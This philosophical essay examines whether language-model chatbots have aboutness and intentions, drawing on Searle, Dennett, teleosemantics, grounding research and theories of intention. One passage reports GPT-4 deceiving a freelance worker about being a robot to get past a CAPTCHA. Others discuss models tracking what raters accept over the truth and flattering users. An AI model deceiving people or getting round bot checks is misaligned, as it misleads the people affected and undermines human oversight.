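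Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and a set of rules in English tells him which symbols to send back based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that he is sending back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those.

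We can set the argument out like this:

1. The man in the room runs the program.
2. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argues that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics". They process symbols by their shape, and the shapes mean nothing to the machine. He thinks any aboutness a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

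Searle held that machines can obviously think, because we are machines, though people often take him to have denied it. He also held that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think. But he denied that anything could think solely because it ran the right program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his broader target was functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of.

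A language model works very differently from Schank's program, and Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that this difference defeats Searle's argument. The essay uses the example of a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model's vectors similarly place words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with related meanings end up close together. Searle's rule book contained no such arrangement of meanings, and the essay concludes that language models do have semantics.

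But Searle said that his argument would apply to any formal principles, and a language model runs on formal principles. The man could do the model's arithmetic with a pencil. At ten seconds a multiplication, a model with a hundred billion weights would take him about thirty thousand years per token, and at the end he would know no more Chinese than before. The essay also allows Searle the objection that the map shows "tiger" is near "rattlesnake" without showing what connects either word to an animal. Still, when the job takes that long, it is less clear that we should look to the man to find out whether anything understands.

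### The system, the robot and other minds

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scrap paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either.

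The last step doesn't follow, because a part can do things that the whole does not. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console will play games that the laptop cannot play directly. Searle considered the possibility that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but this assumes what he needed to prove. He was right that good answers alone don't show that the system understands. He pointed out that we could also describe a stomach as taking in and transforming information, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. Defenders of the system need to explain what makes its symbols information about hamburgers, apart from our reading them that way.

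According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols would have real connections with hamburgers if the computer were inside a robot with a camera to see with and limbs to move. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others work the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. As with the systems reply, his ignorance proves rather little about the whole system, because you can see a hamburger even though the nerve cells that pass on signals from your eye have no knowledge of hamburgers.

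Searle's other response is better. He observed that anyone who makes the robot reply tacitly concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right, so the reply cannot be used to defend the idea that the program is enough. But a machine is more than its program, so one can agree with Searle that no program is sufficient by itself and still hold that a machine running one, with the right connections to the world, has states that are about things.

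The other-minds reply is that we know other people understand only from their behaviour, so we ought to give the same credit to a computer that behaves equally well. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He admitted that we would find it irresistible to attribute aboutness to a robot that behaved just like us if we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that it ran a formal program, he thought, we would take the attribution back. We keep it for apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. His reply answers anyone who thinks that understanding simply is behaviour, but it gives us no independent reason to change our minds about the robot, so we should do so only if the Chinese room argument has already convinced us.

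### Storms and sums

Searle also argued that we have no more reason to think a computer simulation of understanding understands anything than to think a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm will drench us. Many people find this comparison more persuasive than the room itself. He held that even simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would not produce understanding. The man in the room could run that simulation with water pipes, turning a valve for each connection between cells, and neither he nor the pipes would understand the stories. Searle thought the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce aboutness.

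Some simulations, however, do the very thing they simulate. A program that imitates a pocket calculator can add up a restaurant bill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter position, that computers do only "as-if" calculation. Searle himself allowed that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities", but said that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means 4, so on his view we supply that meaning.

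If reference depends partly on history and surroundings, as the story of Twin Earth suggests, meaning is not quite like a storm, which needs water, or a sum, which needs only the right pattern. An autopilot may be a better comparison. Engineers first run the software in a simulator, where its altitude figures are not the altitude of any real aeroplane. Then they install the same software in an aeroplane and connect it to the instruments and controls. Now the figures carry information about a real altitude, and the program flies the plane. The computer doesn't have to be made of anything special for this to happen.

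If aboutness works like this, Searle is right that a program alone is not enough, but the comparison with storms doesn't show that a silicon computer can't have aboutness. A chatbot that tells a traveller about tonight's trains is more like the autopilot in the air than the one in the simulator. It may still lack the right connections, and we don't yet have an account of which ones those are.

### Dennett's vending machine

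All this takes for granted that human aboutness is original. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and borrowed aboutness. In 1987 he described a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a certain state and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight will also put it into that state, and then, we say, the machine has mistaken the slug for a quarter. Suppose the owner then chooses the machine for use in Panama because the quarter-balboa is physically similar enough to work it. The same state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. What the state is about depends on the job people have given the machine.

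Dennett thought the same goes for us, except that natural selection gave us our jobs. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. However cleverly the robot plans, its aims derive from its owner's. If the biologist Richard Dawkins is right that animals are survival machines for their genes, we are in the robot's position. Anyone who says the robot's aboutness is merely borrowed should say the same about ours.

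One objection is that natural selection has no aboutness to lend. The owner in Panama wants to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, but evolution has no wants, and "Mother Nature" is a figure of speech. If no mind gave our states their aboutness, we did not borrow it, and it is original in the only sense that seemed to matter. This seems right to me about the word "derived", but Dennett can accept it with little damage to his argument. If so, a mindless process of selection can produce original aboutness, and training a network is also a process of selection, or at least resembles one.

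The vending machine also differs from a person doing the same job. An American cashier who moves to Panama and thinks quarter-balboas are quarters is making a mistake, whatever coins her employer wants to collect. Her thoughts were about quarters before she left home, and they don't switch to balboas because her employer wants those instead. She can also look more closely at a coin and correct herself. Dennett could say this is only because she has a longer history with quarters and more ways of checking. Even so, the difference suggests a useful test for machines, which is whether what a machine's state is about changes whenever its users decide to use it for something else.

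### What it takes to represent something

Many philosophers have tried to explain, without appealing to an interpreter, what makes an inner state represent something. According to Millière and Buckner, their theories have converged on two main conditions. The state must carry information about what it represents, meaning that the thing represented reliably causes the state. The system must also use that information, so that changing the state would change the system's behavior in a way that makes sense given the state's content. A wall thermometer meets only the first condition, because it doesn't use its reading. A thermostat meets both, since its reading turns the boiler on.

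Neither condition explains how a state can be wrong. Flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never make a mistake. The usual solution appeals to a function of the kind Millikan describes. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents when a bee triggers it. A thermostat can be wrong too, but only because of what its makers and owners want from it.

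Researchers can test parts of this in a language model. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next word should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network might not be using it. To check, they erase that information and leave the rest alone. When researchers did this, models got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that they had been using it. When a model gives a singular subject a plural verb without any intervention, researchers can also check whether its activity wrongly indicates a plural subject, and whether correcting the activity corrects the verb.

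As Millière and Buckner point out, even this doesn't show that the state can be incorrect in the full sense, because for that it needs a function. The example also concerns grammar, and keeping track of grammar helps a network predict text. It doesn't show that the network can represent things outside the text, such as trains.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. The dictionary defines each word using other Chinese words, without connecting any of them to things in the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, which process vectors instead of symbols. They ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world without depending on an outside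 interpreter, and argue that this is possible if the vectors meet conditions like those above.

To explain how a model's states carry information about the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the people who wrote the training text, much as Mandelkern and Linzen do to explain reference. What those people wrote depends on what they had seen and done, so the text carries information about the world. Someone might object that the model's aboutness is therefore borrowed from the writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how a state came to be about something with whether it now needs an interpreter. You probably know about enriched uranium only from other people, but your thoughts about it don't need an interpreter to be about uranium.

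Function is harder to establish. Training a network to predict the next token gives its states the function of tracking text, since a prediction is correct if it matches the text that comes next, whether or not that text is true. Further training can connect the states' function to the world, because people usually rank a chatbot's replies partly on factual accuracy, and the accuracy of a reply about trains depends on the trains. If training keeps certain states because the information they carry leads to accurate replies, carrying that information becomes their function. The chatbot doesn't have to be very accurate for this to happen. A state with the function of tracking departure times still has that function when it gets one wrong, and it counts as wrong because tracking them is its function.

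The weak point is that people rank replies by what they believe, and they can't reward accuracy they don't notice. A state that tracks what raters will accept would do as well in training as one that tracks the truth, and better when the raters are misinformed. This is the frog's problem again, with "true or apparently true" in place of "fly or bee". One could reply that raters mostly approve of true answers because they are true, as frogs mostly catch flies. I think that is reasonable for subjects the raters know or can look up. The case is stronger still when the reward depends on an actual result, such as whether a program the model has written runs or crashes. But then further training could ground a model's states on one subject and not on another.

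Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some narrow domains. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Researchers found directions in its activity that indicated whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held an opponent's. When they flipped a disc in this internal representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, so training plausibly selected these states because they track it. Later work, which Millière and Buckner describe, suggests that the network uses a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single coherent method. That makes its representation messier,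 but perhaps no less about the board. The greater limitation is that Othello has fixed rules and only sixty-four squares, while most subjects people write about are much less constrained.

Critics have raised several objections to the proposal. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that "concepts about grounding are not grounding", so another theory of how representations relate to the world only adds to our stock of descriptions. But stomachs that fit a description of digestion do digest food, even though the description doesn't. In the same way, models that fit a correct theory of grounding would be grounded, so what matters is whether they fit it.

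A more serious complaint is that the functions still come from us. Wojciech Kryszak raised it in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about their paper, comparing a chatbot with an industrial controller that engineers tune until it behaves well. In both cases, people judge what counts as success, but that doesn't mean they also supply the content. Shepherds have bred collies for centuries to suit their own purposes, yet a collie that spots a sheep doesn't need a shepherd to interpret what it sees. Admittedly, dogs could see sheep before anyone bred them, and a network starts with nothing. The vending machine's test seems a fair way to decide. If we started using a chatbot's replies about trains as a secret code for the weather, its inner states would still be about trains on this theory, because the training behind them would be the same.

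That answer makes content depend on history, which creates a problem of its own. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, identifies this dependence as the main target of critics of such theories. Donald Davidson's example was a perfect copy of himself that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. The copy would talk just as he did, but with no history, its states would have no functions and so would be about nothing. The same would be true of a chatbot whose weights a faulty disk had written by accident. One could avoid this by letting a state's function depend on what it does for us now, but then its content would change when we changed our use for it, as in the Panama case.

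Suppose that Coelho Mollo and Millière are right. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from grounding if it is no evidence that a model understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, and note that cells in the brain's visual areas represent edges without knowing what an edge is. Their view is compatible with much of what Searle wanted to say about the room. If the man worked through a trained chatbot by hand, then on their view some of the numbers on his scrap paper would be about trains or hamburgers, and he would have no idea which. Searle would deny that the numbers were about anything. But his example shows at most that the man doesn't understand them, and a state can be about a train without anyone in the room knowing it. Grounding removes one reason to think a machine couldn't have a thought or an intention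 about trains, but it doesn't show that the machine has either.

### Models that meet more than text

In 2026, the main chatbots accept photographs and use outside tools, and related models control robots. These systems therefore no longer fit the usual premise of arguments about grounding, which is that language models encounter only text.

Nonzero's essay treats images as the missing link, since a model that can name an apple through a phone's camera "would know an apple if it met one on the street". Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, had merely connected one kind of vector with another. They imagine recording everything a great many people see, hear and do, and training a network to predict the next moment of the recordings. The network would link "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but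 it would still be continuing a recording, just as a language model continues a text.

They are right that pictures don't automatically supply a function, but pictures do change the information a model gets. When a traveller photographs a departure board, the board causes the pixels, so the chatbot no longer depends on someone having written about the board. If developers have also trained the chatbot to describe photographs correctly, the argument from further training applies here too, with fewer steps between the model and the world.

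Whether a robot's body helps ground its words depends on how the body and the language model are connected. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's body did nothing to ground its words. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this arrangement with newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, bodily positions and actions. Some states in these models survive training because they help the robot act successfully. If one of them locates an apple too far to the left, the robot's hand misses it, and the error is clear without anyone interpreting the state. Searle's man could still sit inside such a robot without understanding anything, but the premise that the machine has only ever received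 symbols would be false.

Tools raise a different problem. A chatbot that looks up tonight's timetable can respond to a cancellation that the railway announced a minute ago, long after the chatbot's training ended. It is then unclear whether the state that is about the train belongs to the network, to the whole system for a short time, or to a loop of searching and checking that lasts several minutes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire their content in different ways. They also suspect that some of this content matches no human concept, because training may favour states that track whatever helps with prediction or reward. A state that researchers label "departure time" might really track something closer to "the time this passenger is hoping for". The label would then be wrong, which would be impossible if the label alone determined what the state was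 about.

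## Is an imitated intention different from a real one?

People often imitate intentions, and we can usually say what makes the imitation false, because some other intention explains what they do. For example, a customer in a carpet shop might walk towards the door with no intention of leaving, to get the seller to lower the price. A chatbot that writes "Let me check when your last train leaves" also behaves as if it intended something. Even if it has an internal state about the train, that state might only record information, as a timetable does. We need to know what a real intention does before we can decide whether the chatbot is only imitating one.

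### Asking why

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If you ask a friend why she is standing up and she says she wants to catch the last train, she is standing up intentionally. The question still applies if she answers "no particular reason", but not if she didn't know she was standing up. It also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of a muscle as one falls asleep.

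We can usually describe one action in several ways, and asking "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. Anscombe's example is a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each later description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and the last gives his intention in the whole action. We can write a similar series for a chatbot, which displays "ten" to complete a sentence and completes the sentence to tell a user when the train leaves. But we can also write one for a drinks machine, which turns a motor to release a can and releases the can to serve a customer. For Anscombe, the man differs from the drinks machine partly in what he knows about his own action.

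People can say what they are doing intentionally without looking to see. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists whatever he buys. The two lists may be identical. But Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if a list says butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket.

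A network in pretraining is in the detective's position. When its prediction differs from the text, the algorithm adjusts the network, not the text. A finished chatbot could be in either position. Suppose it announces that it will answer in fifty words and then writes eighty. The announcement worked as a forecast if the chatbot merely adds that the answer came to eighty, and more like an intention if it cuts the answer to fifty.

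Some philosophers doubt that acting for a reason always involves knowing what one is doing. Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may not know whether he is getting through to the tenth sheet, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Chatbots present almost the reverse difficulty, because they readily explain themselves. A chatbot asked why it said "ten" will reply that the timetable lists a ten o'clock train. But a stranger who had read the conversation could give the same explanation, so that alone doesn't show that the chatbot has an agent's knowledge of what it did.

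### Settling a matter in advance

Anscombe started from what people are doing now, whereas Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from their plans. He argued that we are planning creatures who often settle in advance what we are going to do. Occasionally we pick between options we find equally attractive. For example, you might be just as happy to go home by bus as by train. Once you decide on the train, you look up when it leaves and stop thinking about buses, even though you don't want to take the train any more than before.

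Bratman thought that intentions are more than strong desires. Someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions are parts of plans, and a plan is useless if it cannot succeed given what the planner believes.

Intentions also last. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's later remark that an intention "resists reconsideration". People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves, so it helps if they don't keep reopening every question. They should still reconsider when they learn something new, such as that their train has been cancelled. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency*, a plan also raises the problem of how to carry it out, and rules out some ways of doing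 so.

None of this obviously requires a brain. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a design for an artificial agent along these lines. The agent ignores options that conflict with its current plans by default, though some options can override the default. If an intention is whatever does this job, a machine that worked this way would have intentions.

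Planning is a less natural model for talk. Your friend probably hadn't planned her remark about the train, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) asks why every intentional action must involve an intention if intentions are plans. Bratman answers that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that thing. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He can reasonably try for both, and if he hits one, he hits it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because he was trying just as hard to hit the other, and it would have been irrational to intend both. So a chatbot could intentionally get a user to believe something without having intended to produce that particular belief. That wouldn't be enough for speaker meaning on Grice's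 account, which requires the intention.

These accounts suggest some marks of a real intention:

1. The agent can give a reason for what it is doing, and that reason helped to bring the action about.
2. When the result doesn't fit the aim, the agent changes the result and not just its description of the result.
3. The agent looks for means to its aim and stops considering options that conflict with it.
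4. The agent keeps the aim when irrelevant details change, and gives it up when there is good reason to.

The customer in the carpet shop lacks most of these marks. She slows down if the seller doesn't react, and she never wonders where she parked. But a shop assistant who answers "Aisle four" also shows few of them, because the remark is so brief, so we shouldn't demand all of them every time. Nor do the marks prove that an intention is real. The customer could keep up the imitation by walking out, catching a bus and coming back the next morning to see whether the price had fallen. But then she would have left on purpose, and her intention to leave would be real, even though she had a further purpose.

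### Can an imitation be too good?

According to interpretationism, a thing has an intention if attributing one to it explains its behaviour well enough. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance we use the laws of physics, and from the design stance we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act sensibly. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's rule that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system.

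*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes why Dennett would not attribute desires to a thermometer, even though it behaves as though it wanted to display the temperature. On his view, attributing beliefs and desires to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and talk of wanting adds nothing to the explanation of a thermometer.

Interpretationists can recognise ordinary imitations. They will say the customer doesn't intend to leave, because wanting a discount explains everything she does, including slowing down. But suppose a chatbot behaved, in every situation that could arise, just as someone would who intended to tell you when your train leaves. Nothing it did could then support a rival explanation. An interpretationist would say that the chatbot intends to tell you, and that calling it a perfect imitation misunderstands what intentions are.

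DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this view attributes mental states to too many machines. List expects many people to object that it makes agency depend on the beholder, and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent. The worry about the beholder seems exaggerated, because observers can't decide whether their predictions come true. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Dennett's comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A small shape called a glider travels across the grid, and following it is a much easier way to predict its position than calculating every cell. The glider consists only of cells, but it is a real pattern in them, and Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were real in the same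 way.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a harder case for interpretationism. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one of the parties always says something sensible. When a user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and displays the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but it only looks up its replies, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he was right, a machine can behave for an hour exactly as if it intended to inform you without intending anything.

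Interpretationism is a theory of what having an intention consists in, so it should give the right answer about Block's machine even though nobody could build it. Even with only ten sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of eighty turns could go in 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Interpretationists could better reply that the programmers' intentions explain the machine's good sense, as the wish for a discount explains the customer's walk to the door. That seems correct, but it depends on where the machine's replies came from as well as on its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. Block's machine is a good reason to prefer the supplemented version.

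It is also a poor model of a chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point to evidence that some networks do more than store answers and look them up, which is all that critics sometimes say language models do. Othello has four possible opening moves. Researchers left one of them out of the games they used to train Othello-GPT, and it did just as well in games that began with that move. Another network, trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, at first memorised its examples and got new sums wrong. It later learned a general method and then lost the part that had done the memorising.

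### Representations without steady aims

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, would deny that Block's machine has real intentions. On their view, your friend intends to catch the train only if some state inside her represents her catching it and causes her to act accordingly. The state must also cause the action in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He doesn't shake intentionally, even though his inner state caused what it represented.

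Goldstein and Levinstein ask how well language models satisfy both theories. They start with representation and list conditions from rival accounts of it. Our earlier discussion of grounding did not cover two of these conditions. The first is that relations among inner states should mirror relations among the things represented. On this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of how models represent colours and directions. The second is that the system should reason with its inner states in ways we recognise from ordinary psychology. They conclude that there is "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world.

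This isn't enough for beliefs, desires or intentions, because nearly every theory of those states also requires dispositions to act. A chatbot that can only produce text could still meet this requirement, since a person who could act only by sending messages would still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control robots. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder made more generous offers when it became the proposer.

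Newer systems provide better evidence. A coding agent divides a task into steps, writes a plan, runs tests and tries something else when the tests fail. It searches for means and, like Anscombe's shopper, changes the result to fit the aim. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes an older case that involves communication. Testers gave GPT-4 a goal that required it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots. It asked a freelance worker to solve the puzzle, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then deceived the worker. The survey finds something like an intention to produce a particular effect through language in this case, although the goal came entirely from people.

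Another reason Goldstein and Levinstein give for doubting that current agents have intentions is that users set their goals. This objection seems weak, because a taxi driver intends to go to the station even though the passenger chose the destination. They add that agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, but an intention needs to last only until the agent has carried it out. A stronger objection is that pretraining, posttraining, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all affect what an agent does, and they may add up to a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

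They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, and an aim that disappears when the user rephrases a request is hard to distinguish from no aim. One could reply that each conversation produces a different agent, so a chess session and a poetry session involve two agents with different goals. This may explain why behaviour differs between the sessions, but it doesn't address cases where rewording one request makes the agent abandon a chess game midway.

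Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. The model would then have beliefs and would sometimes be lying. If this is right, a chatbot that agrees with whatever time the user suggests may be insincere but still mean that the train leaves then, since speaker meaning does not require sincerity, as liars and flatterers show.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. What counts as strong evidence depends partly on the theory. An interpretationist needs to know how consistently a system pursues its aims across many situations. A representationalist can also examine the system's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access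 to the network's inner workings, but researchers have not had long to find out which of those states function as aims.

### Answering, sampling and choosing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that all this starts in the wrong place. They reject arguments that begin with the details of computation, and also arguments that begin with a theory of mind and check whether the machine satisfies it. They begin with what anyone can observe, for example that a chatbot answered a question or made a suggestion. They then rely on links between mental capacities. Applied to the train, the argument goes like this:

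1. The chatbot answered my question about the last train.
2. Whoever answers a question knows something, and whoever knows something believes it.
3. Answering is an action, and whoever acts intends something.
4. So the chatbot has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They hold that a chatbot's mistakes don't count against this, because people make mistakes too.

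The argument works only if "answered" has the same sense throughout. We also say that a timetable answered our question, without inferring that it intended to. Cappelen and Dever deny that our descriptions of chatbots are metaphors or loose talk. They are right that most users don't feel they are speaking figuratively, but people don't feel that about the timetable either. Anscombe contrasted "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill", and noted how much more complex the "doing" seems in the second case. If answering a question is like paying a bill, it does suggest an intention, as Cappelen and Dever say, but then the argument's first step is no longer a simple observation. A bank's computer pays gas bills too, and we attribute the intention to the customer who set up the payment.

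Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws on Searle to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, and that such an agent needs original aboutness and must be able to regard its actions as its own. He denies that language models meet either condition. Drawing tokens at random makes their output vary, but "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He says the same of reasoning models, which may produce several solutions and pick the most frequent one without recognising anything as a reason for it.

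Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But a chatbot can also run without randomness by always taking the most probable token, so the draw can't be what stops it from choosing. And if the draw decides only between "ten" and "22:00", anything in the system that chooses a departure time must do so earlier, when the network computes the probabilities.

Randomness needn't rule out commitment either. Someone who can't decide between the bus and the train may toss a coin and stick to the result, and we would judge by what they did afterwards whether they had settled the matter. Similarly, a chatbot's first token becomes part of the input for the next, and later text usually fits it. This may be mere consistency rather than commitment, as when a storyteller keeps a character's eyes blue, but we can't tell which it is from the random choice alone.

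Two other parts of the argument are doubtful. Keshet says training does not use sampling, which is true of pretraining but not of the usual posttraining, where a model learns from scores for its own replies. His case against original aboutness relies on the Chinese Room and the grounding problem, and neither is decisive. Even if he is right about responsibility, being morally responsible for what one says requires more than meaning it. A toddler can intend her father to look at a train long before anyone would hold her morally responsible for what she says.

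### What quasi-beliefs leave undecided

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing new terms for discussing chatbots. The Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the abstract of a talk on his paper of that name, describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the last train leaves at ten if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers is only defining a new word and doesn't claim to say what belief is.

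The word is useful because it lets a programmer say that a model quasi-believes it is writing for a Mac, and predict which commands it will use, without first settling the philosophy of mind. We could also say that a chatbot quasi-intends to tell a user about the train. But Chalmers admits, in a passage quoted by Congdon, that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover it.

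Congdon complains that we learn little from a quasi-belief if a single prompt can reverse it, as when a user tells the chatbot to play a villain. This limits what we can predict from quasi-beliefs, although an actor's apparent beliefs also change with the part, and we can predict a good deal about how someone will play Iago. The more important limitation is that, if Grice's definition requires intentions, a chatbot with a quasi-intention to inform satisfies a definition of quasi-meaning. An interpretationist will say that the "quasi-" makes no difference, and a representationalist will want to know what is going on inside the chatbot. Using Chalmers's terms, they can agree on what the chatbot will do next, but not on whether it means anything by what it says.

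### Whose intention would it be?

If there is a real intention behind "The last train leaves at ten", we still have to say whether it belongs to the network, to the Assistant character or to something that exists only during the conversation.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model infers and represents what a text's likely author believes and wants, and that these representations shape what it writes next, much as intentions shape what people write. On this account the network represents an intention, but that isn't the same as having one, since a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions in detail without wanting to kill anybody.

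However, the novelist's representation leads only to sentences about a murder, whereas a network's representation of someone who intends to inform a traveller leads to a sentence that informs the traveller, as the intention itself would have. So an imitated intention to say something is more like a simulated sum than a simulated storm. Having the same effect isn't enough to make the intention real, since a recorded announcement can also inform travellers, but it removes the most obvious difference between representing an intention and having one.

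In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against casually applying words like "knows" and "believes" to these systems. The next year, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. If it says it wants to help, we can say it is playing a character who wants to help. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

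The same could be true of Marion Starlight, the invented name from the guessing game in which a chatbot says that it has chosen a historical person. After the first clue, the chatbot might still go on to treat Starlight as either Robespierre or Napoleon. If so, nothing has settled whom the name stands for, and the chatbot has no intention, in Bratman's sense, to talk about Robespierre. But a chatbot that writes "Robespierre" in a private note before it gives the clue, and keeps to the note, has settled the matter at least as firmly as a forgetful human player. A chatbot can therefore play a role and still have something that works like an intention. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network settles on an answer before displaying it.

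People often explain role play by comparing the chatbot with an actor. When an actor playing a guard says on stage that the last train leaves at ten, the audience has no reason to hurry to the station, because only the guard means it. But the actor has intentions too, such as speaking clearly and getting a laugh, and they explain everything the guard does. If the scenery catches fire, the actor can drop the part and tell people to leave.

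Keeling and Street examine the comparison through two friends playing *Dungeons and Dragons*, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will say from what she believes and wants, so by the interpretationist's test she seems to have a mind. But everything the Queen does also follows from what Roberta believes and wants, and only Roberta's mind explains what happens when the friends stop to argue about the rules, so we don't need to suppose that the characters have minds of their own.

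With a chatbot, it isn't clear that anyone is playing a part as Roberta does, and Keeling and Street doubt that the network is. They cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside user-assistant conversations, a posttrained model behaves much like one that has only been pretrained, and they find no unified psychology there that could play the part. So the reason for denying the Queen a mind doesn't apply to the Assistant.

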